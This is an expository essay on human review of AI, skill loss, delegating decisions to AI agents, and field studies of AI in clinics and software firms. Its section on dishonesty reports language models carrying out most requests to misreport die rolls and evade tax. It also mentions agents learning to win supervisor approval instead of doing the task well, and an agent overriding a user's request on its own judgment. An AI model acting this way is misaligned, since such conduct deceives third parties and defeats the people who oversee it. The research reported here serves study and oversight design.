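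Whether the organisation has done more harm depends on what happened to the extra 9,000 cases before. If people handled them with a 5 per cent error rate and no review, they made 450 errors, and total errors have fallen from 460 to 35. If nobody handled them, the organisation has caused 25 more errors, which it must weigh against the benefit of serving 9,000 more people.

Review also takes much more time for each error caught. At two minutes a case, the first reviewer spent 50 minutes for every error she found, while the second spends about 22 hours. A manager who sees that figure may well question whether the second reviewer is still needed.

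The result is worse if the reviewer also makes mistakes of her own. Suppose she wrongly changes one correct decision in 200. With the second system, she would add about 50 errors and remove 15, leaving the organisation with 85 errors instead of the 50 it would have without her. She helps only if she wrongly changes fewer than about one correct decision in 660. People can lower the accuracy of a good system in this way, as they did with the hotel reviews.

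These results depend heavily on the reviewer's catch rate and her own error rate. An organisation can't learn either rate just by counting how often she changes the machine's decisions. A low count could mean that the machine makes few mistakes or that she has stopped checking for them.

### When losing a skill matters

People can safely lose some skills. If the ward has a backup system that can calculate rosters, the charge nurse can forget how to build the old spreadsheet. Bainbridge made a related point about industrial plants. If a plant can be shut down simply and cheaply, as an aircraft in flight cannot, the machine can do it automatically, and nobody needs to know how to keep a failing process running.

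This reply doesn't cover the skills people use to judge the machine. A nurse who can no longer recognise an urgent letter will be poor at reviewing the agent's work, as well as at taking over if it fails. A hospital that lets nurses lose this skill should stop counting them as a safeguard.

A better system might also reduce total harm even if people lose some skill. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, in which AI raised detection among doctors of every skill level. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of examinations before AI arrives. Afterwards they find them in 33 per cent with AI, but only 24 per cent without it. Overall detection rises as long as they use AI in more than four-ninths of examinations, or about 44 per cent:

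(28 − 24) ÷ (33 − 24) = 4/9

If the AI is nearly always available, the gain is much larger than the loss. But there is no gain if AI-assisted detection is no better than the original rate, as in the Polish figures. The purpose of detection is also to prevent bowel cancer and deaths from it, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* points out that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces either, and that AI leads doctors to remove more harmless polyps.

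### Tested and untested remedies

Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was impractical, they could practise on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She also wanted alarms for rare events and systems that fail obviously, because an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until it is out of control.

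Researchers have tested shared control more directly than most other remedies. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. This result supports leaving people with a real part of the task, though it does not show that pilots would keep their skills for years.

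A fixed division of work has been tested less with AI. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, the combinations did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers have put much more effort into having the AI explain its answers or state its confidence, but neither significantly changed how well the combination performed.

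Training people with examples of machine failures is promising. Onnasch and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which such training affected how people worked with automation, but none of their 18 experiments used it, so they couldn't tell whether it reduces the harm from a failure. Designers should keep these deliberate failures out of daily work. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a working system if designers make it fail more often to keep them alert.

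The evidence on regular practice is indirect. The Japanese centre kept half of its rooms free of AI, and its doctors' unaided detection did not decline. The Polish doctors also worked regularly without AI, but their unaided detection fell. Neither study assigned some doctors to regular practice and others to none, as a test of rotation would require. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work under both conditions in different orders.

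The nurse's month of grading random letters without seeing the agent's grades could become a version of Bainbridge's hands-on period if the hospital made it permanent. Grading ten letters a day would take 20 minutes, at two minutes each. With an error rate of 3 per cent, she would meet only about six of the agent's errors in 20 working days, but she would practise the whole judgement every day, on ordinary letters as well as difficult ones. The time is easy to justify while the agent makes frequent mistakes, but Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

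## What changes when people delegate decisions as well as tasks?

The nurse who reviews referrals at least knows what the agent should be doing, because the clinic has written down its criteria for urgency. But people tell many AI agents only what result to produce and leave the method to them. Sometimes the agent also has to work out what result the person had in mind. A supervisor then can't check the work just by comparing it with her instructions.

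### Plans, means and goals

Suppose Leah, a hospital manager, lives in York and has a meeting in Edinburgh at ten o'clock. If she tells an AI agent to book the 7.05 train, the agent only carries out her plan. If she tells it to get her there by ten for less than £150, it also chooses how she travels. If she forwards the invitation with the note "please deal with this", it has to work out what she wants, and might book a train, arrange a video call or decline on her behalf.

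The more she delegates, the harder the result is to check. If she named the train, she can easily check the ticket against it. If the agent chooses how she travels, she has to look for conditions she forgot to mention, because a £30 overnight coach would also get her there by ten. If it also interprets her goal, she has to work out what a good response to the invitation would have been, which is much of the work she was trying to avoid.

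In practice, delegating a task can turn into delegating a decision. If the 7.05 train is sold out, an agent that was only carrying out Leah's plan has to either stop or guess whether she cared about taking that train or about arriving on time.

### Weak, strong, closed and open delegation

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi set out a theory of delegation. They define the term broadly, so that a person delegates whenever she relies on someone else's action as part of her own plan, even if the other party doesn't know it.

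Leah delegates weakly if she decides not to book a taxi because she learns that the organisers are already sending a minibus to the station. She believes the bus will come and prefers it to arranging her own transport, but nobody has promised her anything. In related work, the two researchers describe a mild form of delegation, in which one party prompts the other to act without any agreement. For example, Leah might leave the invitation on her assistant's desk, knowing that he usually makes the bookings for invitations he finds there.

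Strong delegation, called "strict" in the 1999 paper, requires an agreement. She asks him to book the train, he accepts, and both know that she is relying on him and that he has committed himself. Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, adds that delegation in organisations usually also means passing on resources and some responsibility. The hospital would delegate in this sense if it gave the assistant a travel budget and made travel part of his job.

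An AI agent is hard to place on this scale. Unlike the minibus, it responds to Leah's request and can write "I'll book it now". But strong delegation requires a commitment, and producing that text may not amount to one. A sceptic could say that Leah relies on the agent much as she relies on the minibus, and that any commitment comes from the company that supplies the agent.

A separate scale measures how much of the task the person specifies. Delegation is closed if Leah names the train and the seat and the agent only has to book them. It is open if she names only the result, or if she lets the agent decide whether to act at all, as when she tells it to book a hotel "if I need one". In open delegation she also hands over some of the thinking, because the agent has to search, plan and choose between options.

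People often have to delegate openly. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that the person handing over a task may not know enough about local conditions to specify it in full. Leah can't know on Friday exactly which trains will be running on Tuesday. Falcone and Castelfranchi were writing about software, but their reasoning closely resembles the case for minimal critical specification.

Leah must also decide who checks the booking. She can read the confirmation herself, ask the travel office to do it, rely on the agent to check its own work, or leave the booking unchecked. She could easily hand the checking to the agent by accident, because its confirmation looks like a check even though it comes from the system that may have made the mistake.

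A capable agent may also do something other than what Leah asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. If she asked for the 7.05, the levels might look like this.

| Level of help | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Literal help | Books the 7.05 |
| Overhelp | Books the 7.05 and a return ticket |
| Critical help | Finds that the 7.05 will arrive after ten because of engineering works, and books the 6.30 |
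| Critical overhelp | Books the 6.30 and a return ticket |
| Hyper-critical help | Books no train and arranges a video call, because Leah's calendar shows a meeting in York at one o'clock |

Leah might be grateful for the video call or furious about it. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that a more intelligent agent is less passively obedient, and so more likely to produce something its user didn't expect. Some conflicts arise because the agent is trying to help, even when it has understood the request. The theory provides names for these choices, but no way to predict which level of help a person will want. It also leaves out agents that pursue goals of their own.

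### Dividing and checking the work

Intelligent delegation comes from a more practical framework that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in February 2026. The framework covers chains in which agents hand work to other agents or back to people. For example, the hospital might have an agent arrange conference travel for 40 staff, and that agent might hand some of the work to another agent.

The agent first divides the job into pieces, and keeps dividing until someone can check the outcome of each piece precisely. A train booking is easy to check, but "a comfortable hotel" is vague, so the agent might split it into a lift, a quiet street and a ten-minute walk to the venue. Other agents or people then bid for the pieces. The contract sets how often the winning bidder must report, how the client will check the work and what happens if the work falls short. It also entitles the bidder to compensation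 if the client cancels.

Each handover passes on only part of the authority. The agent booking the hotels gets access to the names and dates it needs, and if it hires another agent, it can share only some of that access. For high-stakes work, the access lasts no longer than the task and may require a person's approval.

Delegating decisions changes how responsibility works, because an agent that passes work to another agent is still responsible to its own client for all of it. At agreed points in a long chain of delegation, an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. What it means for software to accept liability is a separate question.

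The client can check the work by inspecting the result or paying a third party to inspect it. For some computations, it can demand a cryptographic proof. It can also ask several agents to judge the result and reward those that agree with the majority. If the client can't see what a subcontractor's subcontractor did, it relies on signed reports that each agent passes up the chain.

A signature proves who sent a report, but the report may still be false. If five reports in a chain each had a 95 per cent chance of being accurate, and their errors were independent, the chance that all five were accurate would be about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a more systematic source of error. An agent that succeeds by winning approval learns what its supervisor will accept, which only approximates doing the task well, and each extra layer of supervision adds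 another approximation.

Under the framework, people would also occasionally do work that a machine could do more efficiently, so that they keep enough skill to judge the machine's results. Junior staff would get tasks slightly beyond their current ability, because in many jobs people become experts by doing the routine work that agents are likely to take over first. The hospital might have a trainee arrange ten of the 40 trips, even though the agent could arrange them faster.

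The researchers report no trials of these proposals. Nobody knows whether the overhead of the contracts would outweigh their benefits, although the framework exempts small and simple tasks for this reason. The researchers acknowledge that agents might build good reputations by accepting only easy jobs. No one has tested whether doing an occasional task would preserve a person's skill.

Agents that bid for separate pieces of a job could also make work for each other, as the groups on the conventional longwall did. Every hotel booking might pass its check even though the 40 staff end up in nine hotels, too far apart to share a taxi. The framework makes the agent at the top answerable for the whole job, which should help, but someone still has to think to check whether the pieces fit together.

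### Dishonesty at one remove

Letting a machine decide how to reach a goal can also spare people from saying exactly what they want. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point reported. An honest person would make 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would make 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways.

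| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants, per cent (approximate) |
|---|---|---:|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95 |
| A machine following rules | Stated what the machine should report for each possible roll | 75 |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | 50 |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15 |

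In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half used it, whichever method was available, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to produce more cheating because they make it easier for people to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who cheats by writing rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, but someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie. The researchers had not expected the fall from 95 to 75 per cent when people wrote rules. Those rules were explicit, so vagueness can't explain the whole effect.

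The 15 per cent figure needs some caution. The dial had seven settings, so if only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, a person turning it at random would have seemed honest about 14 per cent of the time.

But random choice doesn't explain how many people cheated fully. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so fully. That is at least 28 per cent of everyone who used it, or twice what chance would produce. The main results also held when the researchers relabelled the dial, and when they compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

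In the next experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. They reported asking for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from humans.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, human agents complied with 42 per cent of requests to cheat fully, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions. GPT-4, then a leading language model, complied with 93 per cent. The gap remained when the researchers gave machines the instructions meant for humans and vice versa. In a similar experiment on tax, where undeclared income meant less money for the Red Cross, the figures were 26 per cent for humans and 61 per cent for GPT-4.

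Three other models also complied with most of these requests. Warnings reduced the cheating, and the most effective one, added to the user's message, explicitly banned misreporting die rolls. An employer who relied on such bans would have to foresee every form of dishonesty. All four models are out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The results still suggest what an organisation can lose when it replaces a human subordinate, because most of the people told to cheat fully did not do so, at some cost to themselves.

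Few managers would tell a charge nurse to falsify rest breaks, but a manager might well tell a rostering agent to cut overtime and meet the rules on rest without asking how it did both. The experiments can't show how often this happens at work, where the stakes are higher and a log of the instructions might embarrass the manager. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions. They also want people always to be able to do the task themselves. In the later experiments, 74 per cent of participants said they would prefer to do so in future.

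### The power to decide what to delegate

In 2018, AI4People, a European forum on the ethics of AI, made a similar option into a general principle. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors proposed a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people should keep the power to choose which decisions to hand over. People may cede a decision for a good reason, such as better results, but must be able to take it back.

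The principle allows a lot of automation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman for the view that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. Leah could stop looking at timetables altogether and still control her travel, as long as she can set the limits and overrule a booking.

Delegation might even make a person more autonomous. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that autonomy lies in reflecting on one's desires and shaping one's life accordingly, which doesn't require making every choice oneself. He used the example of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Odysseus gave up his freedom for a while to do what he had decided to do. In ordinary life, a blind traveller who has an agent compare trains no longer needs to plan around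 when a colleague is free to help.

This argument works best when the agent serves a goal the person has already chosen. If the agent also interprets the goal, it may influence that goal. An agent that turns most of Leah's trips into video calls may save her time but gradually change what kind of manager she is. The argument also assumes that the person who delegates is the person affected. If the hospital makes all its staff book through the agent, the hospital has used its power to decide and taken away Leah's. The AI4People principle doesn't settle what should happen when an employer and an employee disagree.

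People can also keep the formal power to take back a decision but be unable to use it. Leah can withdraw the agent's authority in a second, but she can't undo a non-refundable booking. Like the nurse, she also needs to keep enough skill to do the job herself.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on how people delegate decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, asks the user to approve each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

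Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who approve nothing in advance can only intervene by interrupting, so the higher interruption rate doesn't prove that they are paying closer attention. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17 per cent had little to do with oversight and occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

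Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions return some decisions to the user, although Anthropic concedes that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Across the company's wider platform, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. People may therefore have the least control over jobs in which the agent makes the most decisions.

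These figures come from one company, which used its own model to classify the actions. Nearly half of the actions on the platform were in software engineering. Fewer than 1 per cent of all actions appeared to be irreversible, whereas a hospital has far more irreversible decisions.

### Minimal critical specification for machines

Minimal critical specification, the principle of specifying only what is essential, was advice about groups like the composite miners. These miners knew their own roof and seam, shared the consequences of bad work, and answered to a manager who could end the arrangement. Nobody seems to have compared such groups directly with AI agents, but an agent clearly has these qualities only in part.

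An agent may have more local knowledge than a group in some respects, since it can read every leave request from the past ten years. But it won't know the ward's unwritten Christmas rule unless it asks, and it may not realise there is anything to ask about.

An AI agent shares none of the consequences of its decisions. If it books too tight a connection, Leah spends the night at Newcastle station. Developers can train an agent to avoid bad results, which may partly replace a shared stake in the outcome. But in experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the machines lacked whatever made most human agents refuse to cheat.

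The agent's accountability is also limited. The hospital can log what the agent does and switch it off, so people can trace a mistake and stop it happening again. But nobody can dock the agent's pay, and it doesn't have to face colleagues who are angry about last week's roster, so somebody else has to answer for its decisions.

This suggests that designers should specify much more for an agent than for a work group, including things nobody would think to tell a colleague. For example, a human assistant doesn't need a rule against lying to an airline about a death to get a refund.

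There is also a good case for leaving decisions to machines. Designers leave things open mainly because they can't foresee what will happen, and that is just as true when a machine does the work. A long list of rules about the 7.05 is useless on a day when it doesn't run. Having a stake in the result can also distort a group's work, as it did when miners earned money from made work. An agent works no night shifts, so it has no such reason to push them onto the newest nurse.

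People do not automatically answer for how they use their discretion either. Lumbroso cites a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges who saw identical risk scores used their discretion in racially patterned ways. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and researchers found the pattern only later, by analysing many cases together.

Designers can partly meet both concerns by specifying reasons and limits instead of steps. Lumbroso argues that an agent given an order without the reason for it cannot tell which departures from the order serve its purpose and which defeat it. If Leah explains that she has to arrive rested because she is chairing the meeting, the agent can reject the overnight coach without a rule about coaches.

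In Lumbroso's own example, a few minutes before a lecture, he told an AI system in one sentence that he needed to see the overall structure of his slides and where he was in it. Three minutes later, it had added a clickable navigation strip that he hadn't specified. He concedes that his cases come from a single experienced user and that the system already had much written background from him. He also didn't try a bare order for comparison.

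Lumbroso also proposes that an agent record, for every important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. The agent might record that it booked the 6.30 because the 7.05 would arrive after ten, and that it would have booked the 7.05 for an eleven o'clock meeting. Anyone can test this by changing the time of the meeting and seeing what the agent books. Ordinary explanations are less helpful. In an experiment he cites, they made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

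*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers a more formal way to set limits. People approve rules instead of individual actions, and the rules define a "delegation envelope". The agent acts alone inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must escalate or do nothing outside it. Roughly, an action falls inside if it fits what the person meant, rests on enough evidence, follows the right procedure and has the organisation's permission.

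An agent often can't be certain of all this, so a second version uses probabilities. If p is the probability that an action meets all four conditions, and R measures how serious the action is, the agent may go ahead only if:

p ≥ α(R)

As R increases, the threshold α either rises or stays the same. Suppose the hospital sets α at 80 per cent for a refundable £60 train ticket and 99 per cent for a non-refundable £900 flight. An agent that is 95 per cent sure would book the train ticket but ask before booking the flight.

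This sensibly gives the agent the most freedom where mistakes do the least harm, but it relies on p being accurate. If the agent is wrong in one case out of five when it reports 95 per cent confidence, the thresholds offer much less protection than they seem to, and cases it wrongly classes as safe will never reach a person. The hospital would therefore have to check the agent's stated confidence against its actual record, and repeat the check after each update.

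Members of a work group can settle many doubtful cases by talking to each other, but an agent that reaches the limits of what it may decide needs someone to answer its questions. The hospital can keep those limits tight without much trouble if a manager with the authority to decide usually replies within minutes. If the questions sit in a shared inbox all weekend, the staff will probably widen the limits just to stop more from coming in.

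## Does the same AI give different results in different organisations?

Socio-technical writers would expect two hospitals that buy the same agent to get different results if one answers the agent's questions faster than the other, while defenders of the technological imperative would not. Several recent field studies are relevant to this disagreement, although most of the researchers were studying something else.

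### What a fair test needs

Comparing hospitals that have the agent with hospitals that don't measures only its average effect. A fair test would either keep the AI the same while varying the organisation around it, or vary both and measure each change separately. To vary both, researchers would give some hospitals the agent, have others reorganise their referral office, have a third group do both, and leave a fourth unchanged. They could then measure how much the agent's effect depends on the reorganisation.

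To compare the agent's effect in two hospitals, researchers need to measure how much the agent changed results in each. Comparing results only after both have installed it isn't enough, because the better hospital may have graded fewer patients wrongly to begin with. The researchers also need enough hospitals, or enough patients, to tell a real difference from chance.

### Eye screening and sepsis alerts

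Early evidence came from Thailand, where nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and sent the pictures to a specialist. Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*, which quotes MIT Technology Review, says the process could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle check a photograph for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in under ten minutes.

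Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a system to check photographs of patients' eyes for disease. Some clinics took the photographs in rooms that were too bright, and the system rejected pictures that were too poor to grade. The patient might then have to travel to a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The same software was therefore more useful to a clinic with a dark room and an eye hospital nearby. Beede and colleagues also found that nurses differed in how well they could assess the photographs themselves, so the system presumably helped some clinics more than others. But they didn't measure how much these differences affected each clinic's results.

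A later study in the Thai national screening programme had more favourable results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the system was 94.7 per cent accurate in detecting sight-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients. The system evidently worked well overall despite poor conditions in some clinics. However, regional specialists checked every image as a precaution, and accuracy doesn't show whether patients received treatment. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists as one unanswered question whether an immediate result makes patients more likely to follow up a referral.

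A tool sometimes succeeds only because somebody does work that nobody planned. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins describe an example in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), their ethnography of Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital. The system estimated which emergency patients were at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and nurses phoned the doctors about them. The nurses had to learn when to call and how to present a computer's warning to a doctor who outranked them. A hospital that copied the software without those nurses might well get worse results, but a study of one hospital can't show that it would.

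### An AI assistant in Nairobi

The closest thing to a fair test comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Clinicians still make every decision, but Penda's assistant, AI Consult, sends their notes to a language model at set points during a visit. It then displays a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.

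*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much Penda had to get right besides the model. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version for advice, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then considered having the new version check each visit when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained her plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Testers also kept waiting for alerts that never came, until Penda added the green tick to show that the check had finished.

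Other problems appeared only in the clinics. The tool's advice arrived late because so many clinicians were using it at once, and engineers had to rewrite the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. Penda also stopped the tool from recommending tests that its clinics didn't offer.

For the study, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, graded the notes from 5,666 of those visits.

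In the first month, clinicians with the tool had some training but no further encouragement, and many ignored it. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same rate as in the other group, for whom the system recorded alerts without displaying them.

Penda then appointed "peer champions" to coach their colleagues and told each clinician how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. It also persuaded clinicians who wrote their notes after a visit to write them during it, because otherwise a patient might collect the wrong medicine before the alert appeared. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the others. The reduction in errors also grew in three of the four categories.

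| Type of error | Reduction in the first month, per cent | Reduction after coaching began, per cent |
|---|---:|---:|
| History-taking | 16.7 | 31.8 |
| Choice of tests | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Treatment | 4.3 | 12.7 |

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of what they call "active deployment". The underlying model was the same in both periods, so it can't explain the improvement. But Penda had also changed the tool's speed and alert thresholds, and the clinicians had a month to get used to it. The improvement could also be partly chance. A rough calculation from the published margins of error for treatment suggests that a gap this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed.

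The study also had no group of clinicians who got the coaching without the tool. A clinician who hears every week about colleagues' mistakes, and knows that somebody is counting hers, might prescribe more carefully even without the AI. The reductions after March therefore show the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

The graders saw only the written notes, so a clinician could score better by writing more without treating anyone differently. Errors in history-taking, where fuller notes would help most, fell the most. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. That difference could be due to chance. OpenAI, which made the model, paid for the study and helped to write it.

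### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second study at Penda, a trial that measured outcomes for 9,691 patients and involved 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinician didn't.

Those raw failure rates are slightly lower without AI, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with it. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. The adjusted difference could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

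The clinicians' notes did improve again, with reviewers more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. Coaching may still have contributed to this improvement, even though no one offered extra incentives to use the tool during the trial. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, at a company that had just spent seven weeks coaching its staff, so some of the new habits may have lasted. If clinicians without the tool in the trial had used it before, they may also have kept what they learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

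Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have sent the child home. A missed heart defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days, though one case can't establish an average effect.

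The trial also provides direct but limited evidence on whether the same AI gives different results in different places. The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The best estimate is that the odds ratio at a typical clinic was within about 25 per cent of the average, but there were so few failures per clinic that the data are also compatible with typical differences of nearly a factor of two.

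A socio-technical designer would not expect much variation between the 16 clinics, because they all belonged to one company and had the same records system, training and quality checks. The tool might give very different results in a public clinic without any of these, but the trial included no such clinic.

### More code, and who reviews it

Studies of programmers cover many more people and more recent AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

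The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimated that AI increased pull requests by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

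The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but it had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent.

Quality held up on the available measures. Developers merged 91 per cent of pull requests at the start and 85 per cent at the end, and the proportion of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. But neither figure would reflect faults that nobody had noticed yet, and the merge rate is a weaker measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient.

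The company therefore reorganised its work while it adopted the AI. Nobody can tell from its records whether it would have doubled its output under the old review rules, or whether another company would have found more reviewers. He and colleagues acknowledge that only a comparison between companies could show the effect of things like training and review policy, which were the same for every developer they studied.

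The AI's effects did vary within the company. Adopting it raised a developer's output by about 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022, but by 12 per cent in older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. This is decent evidence that results depend on the setting in which the AI is used, but weaker evidence that they depend on organisation, because the newer collections also used more modern technology.

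Other organisations seem to have less uniform habits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 of them. People continued to review about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The typical rate for pull requests with signs of AI was 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. The review rate fell much more steeply among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automation, from about 50 per cent to below 30. The gap may therefore have more to do with how a few prolific people work than with AI-written code in general.

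### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools reached users. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who adopted all three generations of AI tools recorded 180 per cent more changes to their code and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

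The contrast between the 180 per cent increase in changes and the 30 per cent increase in releases is slightly exaggerated. The first figure includes the work of unattended agents, while the second excludes them because they couldn't publish releases themselves. Without these agents, the increase in changes is about 140 per cent, which is still far more than 30.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to "weak links". People have to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when it's ready, so a shortage of their time limits what faster coding can achieve. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, with zero meaning that it can't do so at all.

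An invented example shows how strong an effect 0.25 implies. Suppose finished software depends equally on code (C) and on the human work of reviewing and releasing it (H), with both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.8 and nothing else changes, output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise it by 26 per cent. If the company keeps the old tools and increases human work by half, output rises by 16 per cent. Doing both raises it by 80 per cent, twice the sum of the two separate gains. On these assumptions, a company that buys the tools but doesn't change the later stages gets less than a third of the gain from doing both.

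However, the formula assumes that the later stages need people, so the example can't prove that they do. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the shrinking gains themselves, which could have other causes. Agents often write more code than necessary, which inflates the early figures, and a developer may put several improvements into one release. The researchers also had little information about quality and none about software that companies build for their own use.

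Some of the limits lie outside the developer's organisation. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. However well a software company organised its reviewers, it could still fail to find more customers.

### How close the field studies come to a fair test

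| Study | Was the AI the same throughout? | Did the organisation vary? | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beede and colleagues | Yes | Conditions differed between 11 clinics, but nobody measured the effect on results | Reasons why results might differ |
| Korom and colleagues | The model was, but the software around it changed | Yes, when coaching began | Moderate evidence that working practices affect the benefit |
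| Agweyu and colleagues | Yes | Very little, since one company ran all 16 clinics | A good estimate of the average effect, and weak evidence on differences between clinics |
| He and colleagues | No, several new models came out | Yes, but at the same time as the AI | A detailed account of how one company coped |
| Demirer and colleagues | No, it covers three generations of tools | Probably, but nobody measured it | Strong evidence that gains shrink between writing code and releasing it |

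None of these studies randomly assigned different ways of working, or tested whether the AI does more good when workers help design how it is used. Penda's clinicians had a large say in designing AI Consult, but they all used the same version, so nobody knows how a version designed without them would have performed. Herrmann doesn't compare the results of his ten ways of organising work around AI. He and colleagues cite interview research in which demanding higher output without giving workers time to learn the tools undermined the intended gains.

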